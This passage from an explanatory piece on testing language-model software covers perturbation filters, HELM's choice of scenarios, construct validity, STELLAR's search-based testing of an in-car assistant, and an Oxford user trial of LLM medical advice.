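Faulty alterations are the most common cause of false alarms, so it makes sense to filter them out before running the test. Word-level changes, such as typos and synonyms, need this more than formatting changes. When the developer of *perturber* asked an LLM whether altered texts still meant the same, it approved all the formatting changes but only 74% of the word-level ones. This question is stricter than the one in *Brittlebench*, where Romanou and colleagues asked only whether the correct answer stayed the same.

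Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how much a filter changes the results. They tested small classifiers, with at most 500 million parameters, on film reviews, news and software bug reports. Their filter uses another model to estimate the probability that each text implies the other, and takes the lower of the two:

score(x, x′) = min(P(x implies x′), P(x′ implies x))

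Checking both directions matters because a text that has lost a condition may still follow from the original even though the original no longer follows from it. A second filter rejects alterations that make the text much less fluent.

On film reviews, deleting the most influential word changed the label given by one classifier, DistilBERT, in 17.57% of cases. Filtering out doubtful cases reduced this to 1.71%. Having an LLM reword the text changed the label in 7.10% of cases before filtering and 2.54% after. Deletion therefore looked more than twice as effective as rewording before filtering, but less effective after. Comparisons of testing methods by raw success rate, like those in the ABFS and BASFuzz papers, could be misleading in the same way.

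The filtered rates aren't exact either. Human judges agreed that 94.7% of the alterations accepted by the meaning filter kept the correct label. But the published counts imply that it also rejected 108 alterations, and the judges considered 66 of those acceptable, so it probably removed some real failures. It also accepted too many crude edits. The two filters together passed 37.5% of the texts with a deleted word, while the judges found only 19.3% both fluent and faithful to the label.

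The filter can accept edits that change a sentence's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" became "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The meaning score was 0.65, and the filter accepts anything above 0.08. A classifier that changed its label from positive to negative would arguably be correct, but the test would still count the change as a failure.

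## Choosing from a stated list of scenarios: HELM

Xiao and colleagues chose typical tasks and popular datasets for BASFuzz without listing the alternatives. Cho and colleagues had a catalogue of 24 tasks, but it contained only tasks for which earlier papers had stated metamorphic relations. Readers of either study have to work out what is missing.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues first described the space of possible scenarios, then chose some of them by stated rules and published a list of what they had left out. Their benchmark, HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the leading attempt to choose scenarios this way.

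HELM has 42 scenarios, of which 16 are core and 26 target particular skills or risks, such as reasoning and disinformation. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations on them. On the core scenarios they measured accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), covering 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. HELM raised the average share of core scenarios on which each model had been tested from 17.9% to 96%. Before it, some well-known models had no test in common.

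### Task, domain and language

A scenario in HELM combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers what kind of text it is, when it was written, and who wrote it or appears in it. The paper's examples include answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English and detecting toxic tweets from Egypt in Arabic. For the shop's email sorter, the scenario would be classifying recent customer emails in English.

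Only HELM's tasks come from a written list. Liang and colleagues listed the standard tasks in each subject area of the 2022 ACL conference, a major meeting on language processing. They acknowledge that the choice of standard tasks is partly subjective. Domains were too hard to list, so they tried to vary them when picking datasets. They kept to English because most of the models were built for it, but added tests on several varieties, including African American English and the English of India and Hong Kong.

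Liang and colleagues followed three rules in choosing from this space: cover as much of it as possible, keep the set small, and prefer tasks that users encounter directly. The first two rules conflict. With six tasks, five domains and four languages, covering every combination would take 120 datasets, while six could be enough to include each task, domain and language at least once. Liang and colleagues chose the second approach. They point out that it can miss interactions, for example if a model detects toxic comments well in general but badly when members of a marginalised group wrote them.

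HELM excluded translation because the models were mainly English-only, and natural language inference because people rarely use it directly. It left dialogue to a companion study. The table shows the remaining tasks and how HELM measured robustness for each.

| Task | Core scenarios | Robustness measured with |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Mild changes, plus a contrast set for one dataset |
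| Ranking passages for a search query | 2 | Mild changes |
| Summarisation | 2 | Not measured |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Mild changes, plus a contrast set |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Mild changes |
| Miscellaneous classification | 1 | Mild changes |

Nine of HELM's 16 scenarios are question answering, so that task would make up 56% of a simple average. The share is this large because HELM covers several domains and skills within question answering but includes only one sentiment dataset, to save engineering work. It isn't based on an estimate of how much time users spend asking questions.

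The miscellaneous scenario, RAFT, contains 11 classification tasks with real applications. One of them, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories such as "declined transfer", is the closest task in HELM to the shop's email sorting.

### The list of what was missing

Liang and colleagues devote a section of the paper to gaps. The missing tasks include copywriting, story writing and email writing, which companies were already selling as products. They call the absence of data-to-text generation, such as turning a table into a paragraph, an oversight. The missing domains include medical, financial, educational and customer service text. They also had no way to compare younger and older writers, or native and non-native speakers of English. The largest gap is in languages. For example, more than 65 million people speak Fula, a West African language, but language researchers have hardly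 any data for it.

HELM has a little coverage of customer service and biomedical text, although "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" says it has none. Its RAFT scenario includes the bank customers' questions and a task on the side effects of drugs. Outside readers can find this mistake only because the researchers published both the list of gaps and the list of contents.

### How HELM measured robustness

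For most scenarios, HELM makes several altered versions of each item, with changes such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, and counts the model's worst result:

robust accuracy = (1 / n) × the sum over all items i of min over t of s(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n items, yᵢ is its correct answer, t is one of the changes, f is the model and s is the score for an answer. If the shop's sorter routes three versions of an email correctly and misroutes the fourth, that email scores zero.

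The formula compares every version with the correct answer, so a model can't score well by being consistently wrong, as it can in a metamorphic test. Liang and colleagues considered searching for the worst possible change, as BASFuzz does, but this would have taken too many queries for 30 models, so they used a fixed list of variants. HELM's figures are therefore more comparable to those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who also used a fixed list, than to a BASFuzz success rate.

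HELM did not measure robustness for summarisation because it is hard to specify how the ideal summary should change when the article does. This excludes the two core scenarios with the longest answers. Even with a written list of tasks, HELM's robustness results cover little free text because, as in the other studies, nobody had a good oracle for it.

For two datasets, HELM also uses contrast sets, in which people have edited items slightly so that the correct answer changes. In a film review, "I would happily watch it again" might become "I would never watch it again". These edits test whether a model fails to change its answer when it should. Tests with misspellings don't reveal this fault, because a model that ignores small changes will do well on them.

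The next table gives some of the results the paper highlights, most of which are unusually large drops. On question answering, the typical drop was 5 to 10 points.

| Scenario | Model | Original score, % | Worst-case score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | TNLG v2 | 72.6 | 38.9 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | TNLG v2 | 60.1 | 40.9 |
| Ranking passages (MS MARCO) | Cohere xlarge | 33.1 | 25.3 |
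| Film reviews (IMDB) | GPT-NeoX | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| Film reviews, contrast set | GLM-130B | 95.6 | 86.9 |

All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but how the losses vary is still informative. TNLG v2 lost 34 points on stories and 19 on comments, whereas most models lost little on film reviews. A tester who had used only the film reviews, which are much like the MR dataset in BASFuzz, would have missed the worst problems.

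On the film reviews, the drop in score also depends on the kind of change. GLM-130B lost 1.7 points with automatic changes and 8.7 on the contrast set. Liang and colleagues suggest that testing with automatic changes may underestimate robustness problems.

Some of the lowest scores are less alarming than they look. On comments that mention Black people, the model OPT fell from 51.3% to 8.8%, but it was probably close to guessing from the start, since 51.3% is about what guessing would achieve. A model that guessed independently on four versions of each comment would get all four right only 6% of the time. Guessing doesn't explain why OPT's score fell only to 24.3% on comments that mention White people.

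Across the core scenarios, accurate models also tended to be robust. Liang and colleagues think this is partly because of how they measured robustness, which makes sense because a model that gets the original input wrong will usually get at least one altered version wrong too. But accuracy did not predict robustness reliably enough to choose between close competitors. For example, GPT-NeoX was the second most accurate model on film reviews but fell out of the top ten when the reviews were altered.

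Results also depend on how the tester puts the question to the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, OPT scored 58.6% and an early Anthropic model 55.8% when the researchers presented each possible answer separately and adjusted for how likely it was on its own. When they listed the answers together, as in an exam, OPT scored 30.9% and the Anthropic model 69.6%. Changing the presentation reversed the ranking and had a larger effect than most of the losses from misspellings.

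### Later versions

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a smaller benchmark of general capabilities. Of the ten scenarios that *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists for it, five were already in the 2022 core: MMLU, OpenBookQA, NarrativeQA and two versions of NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The other five fill some of the gaps in the 2022 list by covering translation, medicine, law and mathematics, but HELM Lite drops sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, passage ranking and summarisation.

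*Pitfalls* studies cheating on HELM Lite by training models on the test sets of all ten scenarios, which is possible because the data are public. A published list of scenarios helps readers find gaps, but developers can also use it to decide what to train on.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) added an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025. The software now includes newer datasets such as GPQA and WildBench, and still measures more than accuracy, including efficiency and bias. But HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that CRFM plans no new features or leaderboard evaluations and that volunteers now maintain the software. HELM was planned as a "living" benchmark that would keep growing, but other groups will now have to fill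 the remaining gaps.

### The BASFuzz datasets on the same grid

The table below uses HELM's three headings to show what the six BASFuzz datasets cover. Rows are tasks, columns are domains, and each filled cell gives the language of the input. The columns for customer emails and contracts, and the last three rows, are additions that show some of what the study could have included.

| Task | General news | Financial news | Film reviews | Customer emails | Contracts |
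|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Czech, German, Russian | – | – | – | – |
| Sentiment analysis | – | English | English | – | – |
| Topic classification | English | – | – | – | – |
| Summarisation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Question answering | – | – | – | – | – |
| Writing replies | – | – | – | – | – |

Four of the 30 cells contain anything. If each of the four languages had its own copy of the grid, there would be 120 cells, and the six datasets would fill six of them. (Five of the 120 make no sense, because nobody translates English into English.)

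The contracts column is empty, although Xiao and colleagues' BASFuzz paper opens with a mistranslated contract and names law and healthcare as fields where such errors could be catastrophic. The failure rates come mostly from news text, so they give little idea of how often a contract translator would fail.

The grid also shows, as a plain list of datasets would not, that all the Czech, German and Russian inputs are for translation and all the English inputs are for classification. So when Phi-4 did well on translation and badly on classification, the reason might have been the task, the language or the different oracles. Sentiment analysis of German text would have helped to separate the effects of task and language.

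A filled cell shows only that the study included that combination, not how much the combination matters. The shop has no use for film reviews, and only the customer emails column matters for its email sorter. "Four out of 30" isn't a meaningful score either, because the number of cells depends on how finely somebody divides the grid. Splitting customer emails into complaints, returns and delivery questions would add 12 empty cells without changing the study. To decide which gaps to fill first, a team also needs to know how often people use the software for each purpose and how serious a failure would be.

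### Does the dataset measure what its label promises?

A cell can also contain a poor dataset. Construct validity is the extent to which a test score supports the claim people base on it. The term comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Unlike external validity, it is about whether the test measured the right thing. The BLEU cutoff in BASFuzz has this kind of problem because it can fail a faithful paraphrase.

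*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., November 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 LLM benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522 of those. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each benchmark, an expert recorded how the paper defined the ability it was testing, where the test items came from, how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

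Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages are approximate. Even so, some weaknesses are too common to be explained by how the papers were assessed. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

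Bean and colleagues also looked at how researchers selected their test items. They give conflicting figures for convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get. In their recommendations they put its share at 27.0% of benchmarks, but in their results they report that 12.3% used nothing else and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would total 39.3%. Just over half of the benchmarks used some targeted sampling, where researchers define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

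The review gives an example of what can go wrong with convenience sampling. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on AIME questions may still fail when the numbers are larger.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the task space and then sampling from it, either at random or by dividing it into groups and drawing items from each (stratified sampling). They also advise checking the items' quality and including some that target known LLM weaknesses, such as rewordings of the same question. A small, well-sampled dataset can have higher construct validity than a large one and costs less to run.

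By this standard, BASFuzz solves only part of the problem, because Xiao and colleagues sampled the seeds at random but chose the datasets partly for their popularity. Liang and colleagues had better reasons for their choice of tasks in HELM, but they still chose datasets partly for convenience. For example, they picked IMDB for sentiment analysis because it came with a contrast set.

### Can any list stand for language ability?

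The shop can draw a random sample from its emails, but nobody can draw one from everything people do with language. Raji, Bender and colleagues made the best-known objection of this kind in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms have arbitrary themes, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that influential benchmarks are presented as similarly complete, but each is a limited collection that particular people put together, so a high score can't establish general ability.

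Liang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can consider every scenario, and that we can't even imagine the full range of tasks until new technology makes us think of them. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) offers a more modest defence, which is that choosing scenarios from a larger classification makes it explicit what is missing, whereas earlier benchmarks simply listed their scenarios.

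That is a good defence of publishing a list, but it works better for some gaps than for others. Translation was on HELM's list of tasks, so its absence from the core scenarios was obvious. Copywriting was not among the conference's subject areas, and the researchers noticed it by looking at what companies were selling. A list based on research topics tends to miss what researchers have not yet studied. The objection still applies to anyone who treats an average over HELM's scenarios as a measure of general language ability. Liang and colleagues advise practitioners to start with the scenarios and metrics that match their use.

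In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at EPAM, an IT services company, go further and replace the scenario with a complete application. They tested models inside a database migration tool, a chatbot that answers questions from documentation and an agent that automates support work. In one experiment, the same configuration change improved the sorting of requests by 4.6 points on one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points on another and made no difference on a third. All three would fall in the same cell of a scenario table. The researchers still see a use for general benchmarks, since they assume that a team has already used public leaderboards to shortlist models.

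## Testing the finished application: an in-car assistant and a medical trial

In BASFuzz, Xiao and colleagues tested language models rather than the programs companies build around them. They argue that most LLM-based language software sends its requests to a ready-made model and does little to the answers, so the software can hardly be more robust than the model. Testing the model should therefore reveal the software's basic weaknesses.

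This fits a program as simple as the shop's email sorter. If the model outputs "returns" for an email about a double charge, nothing later in the program will correct it. The model can also matter most in a more complicated program. Grynets and colleagues tested a support agent and counted the changes the agent actually made in each run. The average ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across frameworks, the code that organises the model's steps. They caution that their experiments don't establish this as a general rule.

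The argument gets weaker when a program has more parts. Suppose the shop builds an assistant that answers "Where is my parcel?" The program has to find the order number in the message, look it up in a database and give the record to the model, which writes the reply. If the program looks up the wrong order, the model can write a good reply about another customer's parcel. The program can also catch some of the model's mistakes, for instance by rejecting a delivery date that isn't in the database.

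To see how much this matters, the shop could check 1,000 requests twice, once at the model's output and once at the reply the customer receives. The results might look like this:

| | Customer gets a right answer | Customer gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model did its part correctly | 900 | 40 |
| Model made a mistake | 25 | 35 |

The model fails on 60 requests (6%) and the finished program on 75 (7.5%). The rates are close, but only 35 requests fail in both. Testing only the model would miss 40 of the program's 75 wrong answers, and 25 of the 60 failures it found would never reach a customer.

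*All Green, Still Broken* (2026) describes how this happened in a real rental-search assistant. One LLM screens property listings against the user's criteria and another drafts a message about them. All 1,553 of the project's automated test cases passed on every change. Yet 110 of 252 bug fixes (44%) repaired defects at four boundaries that tests of separate components never cover, which the article calls runtime, market, flow and system. Six of those defects reached users. This is a single application, and many of its bugs probably had nothing to do with how users worded their requests. But a tester who checked only the two LLMs could not have found them.

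### An assistant that finds restaurants

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested complete applications, including two assistants that help drivers find places. The researchers work at BMW, the Technical University of Munich and the research institute fortiss. Their open system, NaviQA-I, searches a fixed Yelp dataset of mostly American businesses. NaviQA-II, BMW's own assistant, finds places through online services and can also answer questions about the car's state and manual.

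Both assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant records and the LLM uses them to write its answer. In an example from the paper, a driver says "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The assistant replies that it has found Trattoria Pizzeria nearby and offers directions. It also returns a structured record with the restaurant's address, cuisine, price level and rating of 4.5.

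An in-car assistant like this can suggest the wrong cuisine, ignore the minimum rating, invent a restaurant that isn't in the database, or recommend a route that nobody can drive. Testing on a translation or classification dataset can't reveal any of these failures, because those tasks involve no database for the answer to contradict and no search that could miss a suitable place.

Drivers normally speak to the assistant, but Sorokin and colleagues tested it with typed requests to keep background noise and other voices from affecting the results. They tested only single requests, so the results don't cover follow-ups, such as a driver asking for somewhere cheaper after hearing the first suggestion.

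### From 13 features to 11,664,000 combinations

Unlike BASFuzz, STELLAR doesn't need seed inputs. It describes a request by 13 features and has an LLM write a sentence to match.

| Type | Features |
|---|---|
| Content | Type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, payment, parking |
| Style | Politeness, slang, how indirect the request is, how far the driver treats the assistant as a person |
| Perturbation | Missing words, filler words such as "hm", words replaced by others that sound the same |

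The sound-alike words imitate the mistakes of speech recognition software. Each feature has a short list of possible values. Slang, for example, can be formal, neutral or slangy. If feature 1 has n₁ values, feature 2 has n₂ and so on, the number of combinations is

n₁ × n₂ × … × n₁₃ = 11,664,000

Trying every combination of feature values would take 675 days at five seconds per test, which implies about 11.7 million combinations. Three values for every feature would give about 1.6 million combinations and four would give about 67 million, so the features have roughly 3.5 values on average.

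Some combinations make no sense, such as a hospital with a preferred cuisine, so the program applies rules that remove the conflicting feature. The researchers also left out price when testing the BMW system, because back-end problems affected the search for places. That system therefore had fewer combinations than the 11,664,000 given for both systems.

One combination is a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4, a polite tone and no perturbation. From this, GPT-4o-mini wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Its instructions limited requests to 12 words and included ten examples. Two experts who had not helped develop STELLAR reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average.

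To choose among the combinations, STELLAR uses an evolutionary search. It starts with 20 random combinations, sends the requests to the assistant and scores the answers. Then it repeats these steps:

1. It selects combinations that led to poor answers.
2. It swaps features between them. An Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 might become a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5.
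3. It changes each feature at random with a probability of 7%, which is about one feature per request.
4. It sends the new requests and keeps the 20 combinations with the worst scores for the next round.

The search uses two scores to decide which combinations are worst. One combination ranks ahead of another if its answer is at least as bad on both scores and worse on one. When neither ranks ahead under that rule, the search prefers combinations whose scores differ most from the others, to avoid keeping 20 versions of the same problem. It also removes requests that are nearly identical in meaning.

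The search works if failures are concentrated in certain regions. For example, when a slangy request for a bakery with parking fails, similar requests are probably worth trying. A run was limited to three hours and made about 1,000 tests, so it covered fewer than one in 10,000 possible combinations.

### What counts as a failure

The oracle uses one score for the assistant's reply and another for the place it found. Both have a maximum of 1, and a test fails if either is below 0.75. The score for the reply is

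reply score = 0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

GPT-4o-mini judges whether the reply is relevant, how wordy it is and whether it offers a next step. The researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgments of sample replies and checked them with BMW experts.

The other score compares the place the assistant returns with the driver's wishes. If the assistant returns several places, the score uses the best match. The type of venue has a weight of 2, and every other wish has a weight of 1. The assistant gets full marks if no suitable place exists and it returns none.

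These rules have some odd consequences. If the lowest grade for directness is zero, a relevant reply that offers a next step but is as wordy as possible scores 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70 and fails. Suppose the driver then asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and the assistant finds a Chinese restaurant with a suitable rating. If the score is a weighted average, it is (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, which just passes. If the driver had asked only for an Italian restaurant, the same mistake would have scored 2/3 and failed. So an answer that gets one condition seriously wrong can still pass if the request has enough other conditions. A simple fix would be to fail any answer that breaks a condition the driver stated as essential.

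The researchers measured the judge's accuracy on replies by asking ten people at BMW to rate 30 pairs of questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.71 when compared with the majority verdicts. F1 combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the judge finds. If both shares were 0.71, about three in ten of the reported failures would be false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher, at 0.76, but took longer.

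People also disagree about what a good reply is, which is part of the difficulty. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.62 on relevance and 0.69 on follow-up but only 0.43 on directness. The test used only thirty pairs, and GPT-4o-mini had written those answers itself, so the judge's accuracy on real replies from the two assistants could be different.

STELLAR's failure rate also mixes robustness failures caused by perturbations with ordinary mistakes, because it counts any poor answer, even one to a clean and polite request. Testers could separate the two by resending each failing request with the filler words removed, the missing words restored and the sound-alikes corrected.

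### The open system and the BMW system

Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with random choice and with T-Wise, a method designed to cover the possible combinations of any four features. They averaged the results over six runs.

In the navigation tests, STELLAR's failure rate was on average 2.5 times as high as the baselines'. It ranged from 24% with GPT-5-Chat to 39% with Mistral 7B, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o in between. These rates appear to come from the open system, where the researchers could swap models. Dividing them by 2.5 would put the baselines at roughly 10% to 16%. As with BASFuzz, the rates come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often drivers would get a bad answer. The researchers left out three other small models that had failed on more than 90% of requests in preliminary tests. This supports part of the BASFuzz argument, since a weak model can ruin an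 application however good its database is.

For the BMW system, the paper reports that STELLAR "clearly outperforms the baselines" in the number and share of failures, and that the improvement is statistically significant. The text doesn't give how many times as many failures STELLAR found on this system. The figures in the abstract, up to 4.3 times as many failures and 2.5 times on average, also cover a third set of tests, on unsafe requests, so they don't describe the BMW system alone.

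The researchers grouped similar answers among the BMW failures, read 100 from each group and identified nine types of failure. The last column of the table below shows the share of each type that STELLAR found. The baselines found the rest.

| Type of failure | Example | Severity | Found by STELLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call to the assistant fails | – | High | 91% |
| The place has the wrong rating | – | Medium | 79% |
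| The assistant misreads an altered word as part of a name | It can't find "ae supermarket" | Medium | 83% |
| The assistant thinks the language has changed | "Schau me please a bar" gets a reply in German | High | 86% |
| The driver receives technical text | Advice to apply the filter "payment:card" | High | 60% |
| The assistant repeats the request without searching | "Let me search a German bar." | Low | 48% |
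| The assistant can't find a place that exists | It finds no Thai cafés nearby | High | 84% |
| The assistant misunderstands the request | It says it cannot answer | High | 64% |
| The reply is empty | – | Medium | 57% |

Several of these involve the connections between parts of the program. For instance, the filter "payment:card" is presumably an instruction for the search component, and the fault is that a driver sees it. The paper gives invented restaurants as a possible failure, but they aren't among the nine types.

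Some calls may fail because of a temporary fault in the service rather than the wording of the request. Sending the same request again, as Cho and colleagues did in their metamorphic tests, would show how often this happens.

An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems confirmed that all nine failure types could occur. Earlier testing had often found six of them and had found the language mix-up in a different form, so only the misread names and the technical text were new. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that STELLAR is especially good at finding uncommon failures. The evidence for this is mixed, because STELLAR's 60% share of the technical-text failures is the third-lowest in the table.

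### The same models with and without users

In STELLAR, an LLM writes the requests and a program checks the answers. Real users decide what to tell the LLM and what to do with its reply, and they can make mistakes at either step. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial led from Oxford, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). It is the largest user study of LLMs helping the public with medical decisions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

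The trial tests external validity, here whether a model that does well alone also does well when people use it. It doesn't test robustness to perturbation, because nobody made controlled changes to the inputs.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, then read scenarios as if they were the patient. They had to choose among five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

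The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses per group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

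| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

A relevant condition never came up in about a third of the conversations. Even if every correct final answer came from the other conversations, participants used the model's correct suggestion in only about half of those.

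The scoring explains some of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21 in conversation and may have listed more when tested alone. But the control group had to produce the same kind of answer as the people with an LLM, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%.

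Participants with an LLM also did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right care. They did so less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone did so 56.3% of the time on average.

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. In an example about gallstones, the participant didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

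The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and gave the Australian emergency number. Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions, since only 34.0% of the conditions that the models mentioned were relevant. In their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did hardly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Two participants with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. The pair looks like a robustness failure, but under the rule that Romanou and colleagues use, it wouldn't be a valid perturbation, because one message lacks a detail that the model may need. The advice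 to lie down was still dangerous, and worried patients do leave out such details. A test set that accepts only changes that lose no information will exclude this case.

### Could a benchmark have predicted the result?

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 exam questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But the models' scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the scenario right.

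Some of the missing correlation could be noise. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus, for instance, and ten concerned bleeding around the brain, so a model's score on a topic is a rough estimate. But noise can't explain the size of the drop. A shop or hospital that relied on the exam scores would have expected far better results than participants achieved.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

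Simulated patients were not much use for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only about two to three points higher. At naming conditions, simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real participants' scores.

This is a reason to be cautious about STELLAR, which also uses an LLM to imitate users. The problem may be smaller for STELLAR because its developers took the style features from real interactions with drivers, and because asking for a restaurant is much simpler than describing symptoms. One could test this directly by giving real drivers the same goals and comparing their requests, and the failures they cause, with the generated ones.

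The medical results are also limited because the participants weren't ill, the scenarios covered common conditions, and all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Current models may ask better questions, which would address one of the main problems in the transcripts, but the trial can't show whether they do.

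### Realism, cost and comparison

Application tests take a lot of work. The STELLAR experiments, including those on unsafe requests, took more than 24 days and involved over 234,000 tests. The medical trial paid its participants only about £2,900 in total, but it also needed seven experienced doctors, three pilot studies and nearly two months of data collection.

Grynets and colleagues used LLM judges to assess their database migration tool, and the judging cost more than twice as much as the conversion. One judge's verdicts changed on 16.2% of the items when they repeated the test, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. When they compared 216 converted units with a real database instead, they could show that only 108 were correct, fewer than the application had reported.

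Results are also hard to compare between products. BMW's experts helped to choose the scoring weights, and another carmaker might care less about wordy replies. Studies can also count the same event differently. In the medical trial, the models sometimes took too long to respond, and the researchers replaced the 98 affected participants. In STELLAR's tests of the BMW assistant, a failed call counted as a serious failure. Both decisions are sensible for their purpose, but they would produce different failure rates for the same software. Grynets and colleagues deal with this by recording the conditions of every measurement and refusing to compare numbers measured under different conditions.

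Outsiders also cannot easily repeat such tests, whereas anyone can download AG's News and run BASFuzz on it. Only BMW can run STELLAR on the BMW assistant, and the online services behind it may return different restaurants next month. Sorokin and colleagues therefore included the open system, with its fixed set of businesses. Bean and colleagues published their scenarios, conversations and code, so others can reanalyse the data or repeat the trial with newer models.

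A shop with one product has less need to compare its results with others'. It can follow its own failure rate over time, as Terragni advises, if it keeps the test conditions fixed. It may not need 1,298 participants to find the most common problems. Thirty transcripts were enough to show that about half of the participants began by leaving out something important, and the shop could read 30 of its own customers' conversations in an afternoon.

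## Weighting scenarios by how the software is used

The shop can find some common problems in thirty conversations, but that is too few to estimate how often customers run into them. How often they do also depends on what they ask for, so a program that handles returns badly does little damage if few customers return anything.

Software engineers record the probability of each kind of request in an operational profile. Musa (1993) described a systematic way to build one in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. He pointed out that if a deadline cuts testing short, a team that follows the profile will already have tested the most-used functions the most.

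### Building a profile

Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, divide the work into five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that can start a request, including administrators and other programs.
2. List what each of them asks the program to do.
3. Ask an expert on each group of users to check the list.
4. Count or estimate how often each request occurs.
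5. Divide each figure by the total to get a probability.

The main example is a call-forwarding service, where fax calls make up 17% of requests and recovery from a hardware failure accounts for about one in a million. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred entries, and each entry takes about half an hour of staff time.

Weighting tests by use might be worth the trouble. Suppose one function of a program gets 90% of the use and another gets 10%. Each has ten faults, the team has ten hours, and each fault takes an hour to find and fix. Splitting the time equally leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults, weighted by use. Spending nine hours on the busy function and one on the other leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten on the busy function would leave 1.0, so the example doesn't show that effort should match usage exactly. In practice, the last faults in a function are usually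 harder to find than the first, which is a reason to spread the work.

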